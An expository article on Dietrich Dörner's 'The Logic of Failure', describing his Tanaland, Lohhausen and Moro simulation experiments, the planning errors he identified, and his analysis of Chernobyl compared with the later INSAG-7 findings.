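# Dietrich Dörner's "The Logic of Failure": experiments, argument and reception

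## The book and its simulated worlds

*Die Logik des Misslingens* ("The Logic of Failure") is a book by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner about why intelligent, well-meaning people mismanage complicated systems such as towns, firms and farming regions. Dörner, born in Berlin in 1938, did much of the early research at the University of Giessen and later became a professor at Bamberg. In 1986 he received the Leibniz Prize, the highest honour in German research. The book came out in German in 1989. Dörner had already used the title for a Bamberg working paper, *Von der Logik des Mißlingens* (1987), and he used it again, in English, for *The logic of failure* (1990), his contribution to a Royal Society meeting of June 1989. Metropolitan Books in New York published the translation, *The logic of failure* (1996), with the subtitle "Why things go wrong and what we can do to make them right";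 a later English edition has the subtitle "Recognizing and Avoiding Error in Complex Situations". In the translation, Lohhausen, the simulated small town of Dörner's largest experiment, is called Greenvale. The expanded German paperback has a chapter on groups that the English paperback lacks.

The word "logic" in the title refers to the claim that failure follows a pattern. Hachette Book Group, which publishes the current English edition, describes this pattern as habits of thought that suited an older, simpler world but do harm in the present one. Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, illustrated the same worry with an extinct giant deer, whose three-metre-wide antlers were a good weapon but a fatal hindrance among brambles. Human beings can try out an action in their heads before they take it, and this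 ability has let them build traffic systems, markets and machines that now connect things that were unrelated a century ago. But they can take in only a little new information at a time. To find out whether such a mind could still cope with the surroundings it had made, Dörner had to watch people try.

### What makes a situation hard

Earlier psychologists of thinking had mostly studied how people solve puzzles. Funke (1986), in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, a survey of the first decade of research on complex problems, mentions the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals problem, and chess. A person working on the Tower of Hanoi sees every disc, knows the permitted moves and will recognise the solution, and nothing changes while they think. In the mid-1970s Dörner and his colleagues turned to tasks that lacked these features. Funke connects the change with the oil-price shock and the Club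 of Rome's projections of scarcity, which had made people wonder whether human beings could handle such problems at all. Psychologists call the resulting field complex problem solving, the study of how people handle unfamiliar systems with many linked, changing and partly hidden variables.

Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, list five features of such systems: many variables, links between them, change over time, opacity and conflicting goals. A small town that owns its main employer, say a watch factory, has all five. Its mayor must track wages, rents, tax receipts, jobs, the stock of unsold watches and much else. These variables are linked. If the mayor raises wages at the factory, the workers are happier but the factory earns less, and the town then has less money to build flats for the newcomers whom the better wages attract. The town also changes while the mayor deliberates,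 because every year another class of school-leavers comes looking for work.

Much of the town is also hidden from the mayor, who can count the unsold watches but cannot see why customers have stopped buying them. Dörner calls this *Intransparenz* (opacity), meaning that nobody can see all the important variables or all the links between them. The mayor's goals also conflict. The handbook chapter *Solving Complex Problems* illustrates conflicting goals with a manager who wants a large profit but can attract capable staff only by paying them well. A mayor with a watch factory faces the same conflict and must also look after the rest of the town.

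Each of these features makes the others harder to deal with. The mayor could handle fifty unconnected variables one at a time, but when the variables are linked, changing one affects others. If a link is both hidden and slow, its effect may appear long after the mayor has stopped thinking about the cause.

Dörner's classification in the book is slightly different. His chapter on the demands of complex situations covers complexity, dynamics and opacity, then adds ignorance and false hypotheses, and he gives goals a chapter of their own. The added items concern the mayor rather than the town. A mayor who knows that he has no idea how sales depend on prices may go and ask, but one with a wrong theory about it has no reason to.

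### Governing a microworld

A microworld is a computer simulation of a town, region or firm that a participant governs while researchers record what he or she does. Dörner told his Berlin audience that he had chosen this method, which he called highly dubious for serious science, after considering the alternatives. He said that politicians and managers do not much like being observed, and that their biographies contain gaps and falsifications. Pub conversations and readers' letters, he said, mostly show that ordinary citizens think politicians are fools or villains and believe they could do much better if someone let them, so his group decided to let them try in a simulation.

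The participant first reads a briefing that describes the place and its problems, mixing important ones with unimportant ones. The Lohhausen briefing mentioned high youth unemployment, poor transport links to the surrounding country, and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. It did not list possible decisions. The participant asks for information, thinks aloud, and eventually makes a decision. The researchers enter the decision into the computer, the program calculates the consequences, and the participant begins again with the changed town. According to Dörner, most people soon took the game very seriously and reacted to its events with real anger, grief and joy.

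The simulations produce two kinds of record. The first shows how money, production or population in the simulated place changed from month to month, so researchers can tell good rulers from bad ones. The second is a tape of the participant's questions, deliberations and decisions. To look for reasons why some ruled better than others, Dörner's team counted how often certain elements occurred on the tapes, how likely one was to follow another, and whether any recurred at regular intervals.

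The group also ran experiments without computers, putting people into historical situations such as that of the leaders of Germany's Social Democrats in 1932, who had to choose between backing Hindenburg for president and running their own candidate. To stop participants from relying on their memory of what had happened, the researchers moved the scene to ancient China or disguised it in some other way.

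Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, give a further reason for using simulations. People who investigate a real disaster already know the outcome, so the fatal mistake tends to look obvious, and they may mistake sound decisions that turned out badly for errors. In a microworld, researchers observe what people do before anyone knows the outcome, and they can give the same simulated town to one person after another. However, the researchers also choose the equations that run the town, and a "good" decision is one that succeeds under those equations, a point critics later emphasized.

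### Tanaland

According to Funke, Tanaland was the first German simulation of this kind to be published. Dörner and two colleagues described it in 1975, and Dörner and Reither described it further in *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen* (1978). Tanaland is a fictional region of Africa with a variety of animals and plants. Its two peoples are the Tupis, who grow crops, and the Moros, who raise cattle and sheep. The simulation has about 50 variables, connected by positive and negative feedback. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as when a larger population has more children, and negative feedback limits it, as when a larger flock leaves less grass for each sheep.

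Twelve students with a mean IQ of 122 took part. Each played an agricultural and technical adviser whose task was to improve living conditions in the region. "Adviser" understates their power, and Assetivity, a maintenance consultancy that recommends the book to engineers, calls the participant a dictator instead. The blog post *Sim City* (2022), a reader's summary of the English edition, lists some of what participants could provide: fertiliser for fields and orchards, irrigation, dams, medical care, power plants and roads. In the book's version, participants could order as many measures as they liked at six planning sessions spread over ten simulated years. At each session they could also review the effects of their earlier measures and change or cancel them.

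The region of Tanaland was stable when the students took it over. Almost all of them destabilized it, often with catastrophic results, and a participant who gave no orders for ten years might well have left it in better condition. In the book's account, one participant improved medical care and the food supply, and at first births and life expectancy rose. But the food supply grew linearly while the population grew exponentially, so the population eventually exceeded what the land could feed, and a famine followed.

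Dörner and Reither describe participants who were highly committed and took more and more measures as the game went on, so laziness does not explain the result. Many of them, though, gradually confined themselves to a few main tasks. Dörner and Reither found that participants were weakest at dealing with developments over time and with the connections between variables. In the 1975 paper, Dörner and his colleagues drew the strong conclusion that the students had failed because they lacked the mental tools for very complex systems, not because they lacked knowledge about the region.

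Twelve students are too few to support such a broad conclusion. Funke describes the experiment as an exploratory study and a pilot for the larger one that followed. It served that purpose by giving Dörner a clear case of clever, committed people who ruined a working system by trying to improve it. But hardly anyone had done well, so he had very little to compare them with.

### Lohhausen

Lohhausen simulates a small Central European town with more than 2,000 variables, some forty times as many as Tanaland. Dörner's group wrote the program for a CDC 3300, the mainframe then at the Giessen computing centre. Joachim Funke, who as a doctoral student asked Dörner for the code and received it, calls the simulation a milestone that no student of problem solving can ignore in *Lohhausen* (2025). The project took about five years and ended in a 446-page monograph, which Dörner published with Kreuzig,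 Reither and Stäudel in 1983.

Each of the 48 participants served as mayor for ten simulated years. According to Dörner and Funke, this took ten hours of real time, one hour for each simulated year, and the charts in Dörner's lecture divide it into eight sessions. The town's largest employer is a watch factory owned by the municipality. The mayor can change local taxes and the factory's hiring, improve medical care and build houses, and has to find apprenticeships for young people, rent out the town's flats and deal with the swimming pool. No real mayor has powers like these, but they are convenient for the experiment. Because no council can obstruct the mayor, the researchers can trace much of what happens to the town back to what the mayor did or neglected to do.

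With so many goals, no single figure can measure how well a participant governed. Dörner's group therefore combined objective and subjective measures into one general score and compared the twelve best participants with the twelve worst. Funke reports that the worst group's towns did less well on the capital of the factory, the town and the bank, on production and sales, and on the numbers of inhabitants and unemployed. Part of that gap presumably follows from the scoring itself, since a failing factory would lower a mayor's score. Funke adds that, on some variables, even the good participants achieved less than people who knew the system could, though he questions whether a higher value is always better.

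In the lecture, Dörner presented one mayor from each end of the scale, under the code names Konrad and Marcus. Both had governed the same town for 120 months. Dörner's chart tracks capital, the inhabitants' satisfaction, production, the number of people looking for housing, and unemployment under each man. For Konrad, the successful one, the labels run from capital, satisfaction and production at the top to housing seekers and the unemployed at the bottom. For Marcus, the unemployed are at the top, and capital and production are at the bottom.

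Dörner openly said that he picked extremes for the sake of vividness. The pair therefore shows the range of outcomes but gives little idea of an ordinary mayor. The same is true of the comparison of twelve with twelve, which leaves out the middle half of the participants.

Still, some participants had coped, so a heading in the German edition describes Lohhausen's fate as "not quite so lamentable", in contrast to Tanaland's. This let Dörner compare participants like Konrad, who had succeeded, with those like Marcus, who had not. He said that neither intelligence nor education accounted for the difference, a claim that started a long dispute. Instead, he examined how the two groups set goals, asked questions and made decisions.

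### Moro

By January 1983 Dörner's group had also begun to give participants the role of development workers in a simulated Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Moro, which simulates a semi-nomadic people on the southern edge of the Sahel, is the microworld of this kind that researchers have since used most fully. It is a separate program from Tanaland and sets a different task, but the two are easy to confuse because one of Tanaland's two peoples is also called the Moros. The summary of the English edition in *Sim City* wrongly identifies the Tanaland games as the experiments that Dörner published with the Royal Society; that 1990 paper deals with Moro. Kirkus Reviews describes a participant in the book as a commissioner in charge of an arid African region, which could refer to either simulation. The contents list of the German paperback has headings for Tanaland and Lohhausen but not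 for Moro, so Dörner's papers are the primary source for findings about Moro.

In the simulation Dörner and Güss describe, about 500 Moros live mainly from millet and cattle. Women, children and the old work in the fields, and the men take the herds out into the savanna and the semi-desert. Life expectancy is low and famine is not rare. The participant spends 20 simulated years among them as a development worker, with instructions to improve their living conditions but no definition of improvement. In the usual version, he or she sits at a desk with a three-page introduction and a map, and does not use the computer. A member of the research team operates it, answers questions, and reads out complaints from the Moros and alarm messages when things go badly wrong.

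This arrangement is a concrete example of opacity. The program simulates 65 variables, and the participant can ask about 45 of them, including the number of cattle, the millet harvest, infant births, rainfall, the groundwater level and the spread of the tsetse fly, which carries cattle disease, but has to think of asking. The participant also has to think of what to do, because the researchers do not provide a list of the 25 measures the program allows, such as drilling wells, setting up a field hospital, buying fertiliser, or trading in cattle and millet. When a participant suggests something the program cannot handle, such as tourism or an appeal to the United Nations for more money, the experimenter turns it down with some plausible reason. The money is a loan, so the participant should earn as well as spend.

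This world is small compared with Lohhausen, and Dörner and Güss reduce its main difficulty to keeping five things in balance: people, millet, cattle, pasture and water. A participant can lose that balance by starting with a sensible idea. He or she sees that water limits the herds and uses the loan to pay for wells. The extra water supports more cattle, which provide more food and something to sell, so the participant is encouraged to drill more wells and perhaps buy more animals. For several years, every figure the participant asks about looks better than the last.

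Meanwhile, the amount of grass the cattle eat and the groundwater level have also been changing, and Dörner and Güss list both among the things that are not immediately obvious. Once the larger herd eats grass faster than it grows back, the pasture shrinks, and beyond a certain point the damage is irreversible. The wells also keep lowering the groundwater. Neither process gives a warning while it is still easy to stop. When the pasture gives out or the wells fail, the cattle die, and people who lived on millet and cattle have only millet left, which leads to famine. By then the first wells are years old, and the participant may no longer connect them with the dead cattle.

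## How planning goes wrong, step by step

Dörner divides action in a complex situation into five stages: setting goals; gathering information and building a model; predicting; planning and acting; and checking the results. People move back and forth between these stages. For example, a mayor who checks the unemployment figures may find he has to change his goals. But a mistake in an early stage usually damages the later ones.

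### Goals

Many goals in complex situations are stated as comparatives. Dörner gave his Berlin audience the examples of making a housing estate "more livable", making traffic flow "better" and making a pedestrian zone "cosier". He said such words always show that people do not know exactly what they want. A planner who has to make an estate more livable still does not know whether to plant trees, open shops or run more buses.

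The remedy is to break the goal into parts. In his handbook chapter *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen*, which draws heavily on Dörner's book, the psychologist Harald Schaub gives the example of a manager who wants his firm to "do better". The manager must decide whether that means more production, more profit, better working conditions or new products.

People who skip this step still have to do something, so they deal with whatever looks worst. Dörner calls this repair-service behaviour, because the person goes from fault to fault like a repairman answering calls. A mayor of Lohhausen might start on the swimming pool because bathers are complaining, then abandon it when tenants complain more loudly about housing. The loudest complaint is not always the most important, and nobody complains about problems that haven't happened yet. But according to passages that Schaub quotes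 from the book, Dörner thought muddling through was still better than doing nothing if someone could not make a goal concrete.

Goals can also conflict without anyone noticing. A mayor who doesn't realize that wages and profits conflict raises wages when the workers are unhappy and cuts them when profits fall, so solving each problem creates the other. If he knew about the conflict, he could look for a balance. Scattered Thoughts, a blog with detailed notes on the English edition, adds that people forget some goals because nothing is wrong yet. Someone who wants to stop insects from eating the crops also wants the local ecosystem to survive, but may not think of it until the insecticide has damaged it.

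### Information and models

Schaub compares a system of linked variables to a spring mattress, which wobbles in many other places when someone pushes down on one spot. To foresee such effects, a person needs not only facts but also a model, meaning an idea of which variables affect which.

One team in Moro used a model that left out too much. The team reasoned that 1,000 cattle, growing by 25 per cent a year, would produce 250 new animals, while the Moros slaughtered only 150. It therefore sold every animal above 1,000 and at first earned a lot of money. But Dörner and Güss explain that a herd of young animals does not breed at that rate, sleeping sickness kills many cattle, and a growing population eats more of them. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to spend heavily to bring it back to the necessary 2,800 or so.

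Other participants never stay with a subject long enough to build a model. They jump from housing to the factory to the schools and finish nothing, a pattern Dörner calls thematic vagabonding. Each jump brings relief from a question that was becoming difficult, and the activity can look like competence.

Encapsulation is the opposite mistake. A person withdraws into the details of one manageable part of the problem and neglects the rest. Schaub describes a participant who, as mayor of a simulated town, took up the question of how old people could make telephone calls. The participant calculated the average walking time to every telephone box and used a ruler to work out where to put new ones. The calculations may have been correct, but they left no time for the town's main problems.

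People may also settle on a single-cause explanation, tracing everything back to one variable, such as the workers' happiness. In the book, Dörner points out that this leaves less to analyse now and less information to collect later. The explanation is also hard to give up because it seems to account for the whole system. When events contradict it, people can keep believing it indefinitely by noticing only the facts that fit, or by deciding that special circumstances interfered on this occasion.

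### Time

The longest chapter of the German edition is about developments over time. In it, Dörner discusses water lilies, grains of rice and the spread of AIDS under a single heading. At this stage, people need an idea of how a process will continue. According to the passages Schaub quotes, they often take the trend that currently pleases or worries them most and extend it in a more or less straight line.

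An invented example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a region has 1,000 inhabitants and can feed 1,100. Its population grows by 5 per cent a year, and each year new fields add enough food for another 80 people. After *t* years there is food for 1,100 + 80*t* people, and the population is 1,000 × 1.05^*t*.

| Year | People the region can feed | Population | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
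| 5 | 1,500 | 1,276 | 224 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,629 | 271 |
| 15 | 2,300 | 2,079 | 221 |
| 20 | 2,700 | 2,653 | 47 |
| 21 | 2,780 | 2,786 | −6 |
| 25 | 3,100 | 3,386 | −286 |

For ten years the surplus grows. An adviser who reviews his work in year 10 finds the region better fed than ever, and if he extends the trend in a straight line, he will expect surplus food for about 530 people in year 25. Instead, there will be 286 more people than the region can feed. The population grows by 5 per cent a year, so it gains 50 people in the first year, 81 in the eleventh and 133 in the twenty-first, while food production rises each year by enough to feed another 80. Raising that figure to 100 would only delay the start of the shortage from year 21 to year 28. The participant in Tanaland caused the same problem by improving medical care and the food supply together.

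#### The cold store

The rulers of Tanaland might have failed simply because they had too much to keep track of. Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner (1987) used a much simpler task in *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System*. The participant has to bring a cold store to a target temperature using a single control. But Andresen and Schmid explain in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* that the temperature also changes when nobody touches the control, that it changes nonlinearly, and that the participant sees the effects of a decision only after a delay. They compare the task to adjusting blood sugar with insulin or steering an economy with interest rates.

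*Oh no, the forest is burning!* (Smith, Hermida and Güss, 2022) describes a later version. The automatic control in a supermarket's cold store has broken down, and the manager must keep perishable goods at 4 °C by turning a wheel with a scale from 0 to 200. The game lasts 13 minutes and has 100 cycles of eight seconds. The score adds up how far the temperature was from the target in each cycle, so overshooting 4 °C worsens the score.

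Strohhecker reports in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* that participants in the original experiment failed to control the temperature. The notes on Scattered Thoughts suggest one reason. In the book's experiments with simple systems, some participants did not seem to form any idea of how the system worked and just tried to match settings with readings. That cannot work when the present reading results from an earlier setting.

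The delay also leads people to overcorrect. As one reader summarizes Dörner, people expect an action to have its effect at once or not at all. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the store is at 10 °C and should be at 4 °C, and that each notch on the wheel cools it by 2 °C, but only after five cycles. Three notches would be right. The manager turns the wheel one notch, sees no change, and turns it another notch in each of the next four cycles. By the time the thermometer drops to 8 °C, he has turned it five notches and the store is on its way to 0 °C. When he sees it getting too cold, he turns the wheel back, again sees no immediate effect, and turns it back too far. Each decision is a reasonable response to the thermometer, but the reading reflects the wheel's setting five cycles earlier. To do better, he would have to wait for each change to take effect, which is hard while food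 is spoiling.

People also have trouble with changing quantities even when there is no delay. Strohhecker gave 79 business students simple paper tasks. In one, they saw how many people entered and left a bank each minute and had to say when the bank was fullest. The students scored 49 per cent on average across the tasks. Their scores were moderately correlated with their results in a simulated stockroom, but the correlation almost disappeared once he took intelligence and economic knowledge into account. So the confusion is widespread, but it may explain little of why some people manage such systems worse than others.

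### Planning and checking

A plan should allow for side effects and things going wrong. People tend to assume that everything will go smoothly, a habit Dörner names after Rumpelstiltskin, who announces that he will brew today, bake tomorrow and fetch the queen's child the day after.

Success encourages a different mistake, methodism, which means applying a procedure that worked before without checking that conditions are still the same. Dörner took the word from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Dörner and Güss watched methodism develop in a group running a simulated chocolate company. When sales were low, the group correctly concluded that it had too few orders, and its measures worked. When sales of one product fell later, the group repeated those measures, but this time the company had too few sales representatives. Nobody had checked for this because, as one member explained,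 they already knew how sales worked.

After acting, people need to check the effects of their decisions. Failing to do so is called ballistic action, because a cannonball can't be steered after it is fired. One Moro team spent a lot of money, partly on nutrition specialists, to change what the Moros ate. The campaign worked, and the Moros ate less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle. But it had already moved on to other problems and never noticed. Not checking cost this team a profit, but it can just as easily hide a disaster. Dörner and Güss suspect that ballistic action appeals to people because it keeps them from discovering that they have failed.

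When a failure is too big to overlook, people look for excuses. They blame hostile forces, including the experimenter, or change the goal after the fact. When the people in a simulation were dying at a terrible rate, one of Dörner's participants said the aim had been to improve the population's structure.

Others became harsh. Dörner told his Berlin audience about participants who turned a village into a forced-labour camp surrounded by barbed wire, or threatened factory workers with execution for "sabotage" when production fell. One participant, when told of a famine, said that the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Some fled instead. They developed headaches, forgot appointments, or suddenly wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment. He reported a statistically significant tendency towards aggression and flight among unsuccessful participants.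 These people knew that no one was really starving, so their reactions do not show how they would treat real villagers. But nobody had asked them to be cruel, and they became cruel when they were losing control.

### Good and bad mayors in Lohhausen

The best evidence that these habits go together with failure comes from Lohhausen, where some mayors succeeded. For each session, Dörner's group recorded how a mayor's decisions were spread across the areas of town life, then calculated how closely one session resembled the next. Successful mayors had fairly high correlations, meaning that they shifted their attention only moderately, while unsuccessful mayors kept changing direction.

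At the start, both groups asked similar questions. As the sessions went on, the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers in their own words. When told that 353 apprentices had no place, a successful mayor would say something like "Aha, so 353 school-leavers without a training place."

The successful mayors kept a steady focus but made more decisions than the unsuccessful ones, both in total and for each aim. They combined a main measure with others that supported it. Relieving the housing shortage, for instance, takes both building work and the money to pay for it. Successful mayors tended to make their decisions together at the end of a session, whereas unsuccessful ones made isolated decisions throughout it. The successful mayors also stopped more often to consider whether their way of working suited the problem.

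Dörner was again comparing extremes, so the differences are probably larger than those between two ordinary mayors. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Jumping between problems can ruin a town, but mayors may also jump around more when their town is failing, because they face more alarming problems. Both groups began with similar questions and drew apart later, which would fit either explanation, or both.

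### Why people do it

Dörner's explanation starts with the slowness of conscious thought, which leads people to save effort. Treating the most obvious fault, accepting one central cause or repeating the last method is easier than working out how the parts of a system affect one another.

People also have a poor memory for how things develop, which adds to the difficulty. They grasp arrangements in space more easily than changes over time, and they notice a system's present state more readily than its direction. Andresen and Schmid say a graph of past temperatures might help with the cold store, either by relieving a person's memory or by making the pattern easier to recognize. They designed an experiment with 80 people to distinguish these possibilities, but their abstract contains no results.

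People, even intelligent ones, also focus on the problem of the moment and do not think about problems they do not yet have. Someone dealing with a water shortage, for example, does not consider the overgrazing that more water will cause years later.

Dörner gives particular weight to the sense of competence, a person's feeling of being able to cope. In the lecture he built it into a mathematical model. People usually have several intentions but can pursue only one at a time. Each intention has a "selection pressure", *A*, and the one with the highest pressure wins:

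*A* = min [ *w* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *T*))), *w* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*T* − *t*))) ]

Here *w* is the importance of the intention, *t* is the present time and *T* is the deadline, while *a* and *b* depend on how effective the person expects to be. The pressure rises along an S-shaped curve as the deadline approaches and falls afterwards. Setbacks also lower it, which allows another intention to take over. When Dörner changed only the expected effectiveness, the behaviour changed from calmly pursuing one aim after another to thematic vagabonding or encapsulation.

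The model also includes what Dörner calls an emergency reaction. Its probability is one minus the expected effectiveness, so someone who expects to succeed 30 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of reacting this way. People in this state think less and act faster. According to Dörner and Funke, they also reflect less on themselves, take more risks, break rules more readily and test their theories less. Dörner regards the reaction as a relic of human evolution that made sense against a sabre-toothed tiger but not in response to a warning on a screen.

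Dörner said in the lecture that some people keep their confidence because they can think in metaphors. A person who knows nothing about refrigerator production can get a first idea of it from the steps in rolling a cigarette, and so always has something to try. Unsuccessful participants kept complaining that they had no ideas. Dörner's participants did differ in self-confidence, as the theory requires. His computer model produced behaviour that looked human, but he admitted that he did not yet know whether it could predict what a real person would do.

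### The list of 24 errors

Nearly forty years after the lecture, Dörner and Güss returned to these mistakes and sorted 24 of them into six steps. They added a step, noticing that there is a problem, before the five in the book. They had observed 75 German and Austrian managers and about 650 students from five countries in three microworlds: Moro, the chocolate company and a game about fighting forest fires. One simple mistake at the new step came from the fire game. Participants saw no fire at the start and decided to wait, although their fire engines were slow and they could have used the time to spread them out.

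The list also includes mistakes people make because they are in a group. Three members of a chocolate-company team made peace after a long quarrel and agreed to follow the majority from then on. When one of them later made a very good proposal, another reproached him for starting again, and he gave up.

The larger change is in the explanation. In 1983 Dörner started from the limits of the mind, although he already gave confidence an important role. In their 2022 paper, Dörner and Güss argue that people make these errors mainly to protect their sense of competence. They compare competence to a tank that success fills and failure drains. Feeling certain about what will happen and feeling accepted by others also help fill it. An action that does nothing for the Moros may therefore still help the person who takes it feel competent.

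The need to protect a sense of competence would explain why intelligent people persist in behaviour that does not work, but it can explain almost anything else too. Some groups spent 90 of their 180 minutes collecting information before they made a decision, and Dörner and Güss argue that this delay spared them the risk of failing. Another group began drilling wells and spraying insecticide straight away, which Dörner and Güss interpret as an escape from a feeling of weakness. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure the sense of competence separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from what they saw and heard, often adding "probably", and left the testing to later research.

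They compare their method to an ethnographer's, who observes and describes. They state that they did not measure which errors are more frequent in which situations, or whether managers make different errors from students. They also did not examine in detail how hierarchies, working conditions or culture contribute to the errors.

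## Chernobyl as a test of the argument

The mistakes described so far happened in simulations, but early in the book Dörner also discusses a real disaster, in a section titled "Tschernobyl in Tanaland" in the German edition. On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Fallout contaminated large areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and the authorities evacuated and resettled more than 336,000 people. If the crew in the control room made the same mistakes as the students who ruined Tanaland, then Dörner's findings also apply to trained professionals with a great deal to lose.

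### How the reactor worked

A nuclear power station makes steam with the heat from splitting uranium atoms. When a slow neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits and releases two or three fast neutrons. These must slow down before they are likely to split other nuclei, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Physicists use *k* for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the power is steady, below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. If *k* is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred generations.

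Markus Salge, in *Lessons from the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, describes the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Its core was a cylinder of graphite bricks, about 12 metres across and 7 metres high. The fuel sat in 1,661 tubes that ran through the core and carried water. The water boiled, and the steam drove turbines. The operators controlled the reaction with 211 neutron-absorbing rods. Pushing rods in lowered the power, and pulling them out raised it.

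The danger came from combining graphite with water. Water slows neutrons, but it also absorbs some of them. Western light-water reactors use water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons, so if the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction stops. At Chernobyl, the graphite slowed neutrons whether or not there was water in the tubes, so when water was lost, fewer neutrons were absorbed and more were left to split uranium. The extra heat turned more water into steam, and the power rose again. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and say a reactor has a positive void coefficient if more steam strengthens the reaction.

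Xenon also made the reactor harder to control. The gas builds up in the core after power is reduced and absorbs neutrons, so the operators have to pull out control rods just to keep the power steady.

### The night of 25 to 26 April

The blog post *Dietrich Dorner* (2008) summarizes the book's account of the accident. Hofinger, Rek and Strohschneider (2006), who all studied psychology at Bamberg, describe the night of the accident in more detail in *Menschengemachte Umweltkatastrophen* and apply Dörner's concepts to it.

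The engineers wanted to know whether, after an emergency shutdown cut off the turbine's steam, the turbine would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps for a while. They planned to run the test at about 25 per cent of full power, but on the afternoon of 25 April Kiev asked for more electricity, and the crew had to hold the reactor at half power until 11.10 p.m. Xenon built up in the meantime. At midnight a new shift of operators took over without a full briefing, while the engineers in charge of the test had already been at work for more than twelve hours.

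About half an hour later, the power fell to 1 per cent. According to the blog's summary, an engineer had miscalculated. Hofinger and colleagues think the operator, who was lowering the power by hand to save time, went by the reactor's present state and overlooked how quickly the fall was accelerating, much as the manager of the cold store did.

The crew pulled out rods to bring the power back up, but reached only 7 per cent and decided to go ahead anyway. They switched on all eight main cooling pumps to steady the reactor. The extra water absorbed more neutrons and the steam pressure dropped, so the crew had to pull out still more rods. They also disabled a device that would have stopped the reactor when steam pressure fell. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but in the book's version only six to eight were left.

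Shortly before 1.24 a.m., the crew closed a steam pipe to begin the test, and the power shot up. The operators tried to push the rods back in, but by this account the heat had bent the channels and the rods stuck. Then the reactor exploded.

### Dörner's reading

In passages that Salge quotes from the English edition, Dörner attributes the immediate causes of the accident "entirely" to "psychological factors" and denies that the sophistication of the technology made the difference. The operators acted deliberately and believed they were acting properly. Nobody in the control room had fallen asleep or overlooked a signal. The operators were respected experts who had recently received an award because their reactor had supplied electricity for long periods without interruption.

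The crew's expertise is part of Dörner's explanation. The operators overcorrected, and they trusted their experience with this reactor more than the rules. They broke rules because, in Dörner's words, "breaking safety rules is usually reinforced, which is to say, it pays off". Safety rules include a safety margin, so a single violation seldom causes an accident, but it immediately saves time and trouble. After enough harmless violations, people conclude that the rule is exaggerated. Hofinger and colleagues add that a team passes this attitude on to new members, and anyone who still wants to follow the rule has to justify the inconvenience to the others.

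Salge built a small computer model of this process, which he calls "flirting with disaster". In the model, an operator with too many tasks starts bypassing rules, gets more done, has no accident and so bypasses more rules. An accident happens in month 85, and the operator goes back to obeying the rules despite the pressure of work. Salge simply assumed that bypassing rules doubles a worker's output. His model makes the mechanism easier to follow, but it provides no evidence that the mechanism operated at Chernobyl.

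### What the investigators changed

Soviet experts first explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. A safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found their explanation plausible and based its own report on it. *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* quotes the verdict that the root cause lay in "the so-called human element". This was still the agency's official account when Dörner published his book in 1989. The group revised it in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

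The most important change concerned the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came back down, the graphite first pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite moderates them, so this strengthened the reaction there. With almost all the rods withdrawn, the emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power before lowering it, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The group could not say for certain what started the final surge, but it considered the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". In the book's version the rods went in too late, whereas on this newer account the operators may have helped to destroy the reactor by trying to shut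 it down.

Engineers had discovered the defect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The operators also knew less than Dörner's account suggests. The computer that calculated how many rods' worth of absorption remained in the core stood about 50 metres from the control desk. It took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and became unreliable during the test. The IAEA group thought the operator probably did not know the figure at the critical time, although he probably knew it was falling. In Hofinger and colleagues' account, the shift leader asked about the rods a few minutes before the explosion and learned that there were far too few, but the engineer in charge still decided to continue. However, they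 say in a note that they could find no number in the literature, and that perhaps nobody in the plant knew it.

Even with the right number, the operators would not have known how much danger they were in. They thought the minimum was there to help them spread power evenly through the core, and did not know that it also limited the void coefficient. With few rods in the core, the water absorbed a larger share of the neutrons, so losing it had a larger effect. At low power, and with the detectors inside the core switched off, the operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and might need to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. This was opacity in Dörner's sense, and much of it came from the plant's design.

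The group also went back over the rules that the operators had supposedly broken:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They let the power collapse by mistake | The cause is unknown, and there was no operator error as such |
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat (about 20 per cent) against the rules | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They ran all eight pumps, some of them too hard | No document forbade using eight pumps, but excessive flow rates did break the rules |
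| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the signal might only have brought the explosion forward |
| They left too few rods in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than the 1986 report had indicated |

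The trade magazine NEI adds that informal reports suggest an equipment failure caused the collapse in power. This matters for Dörner's argument because he uses the collapse as a prime example of overcorrection.

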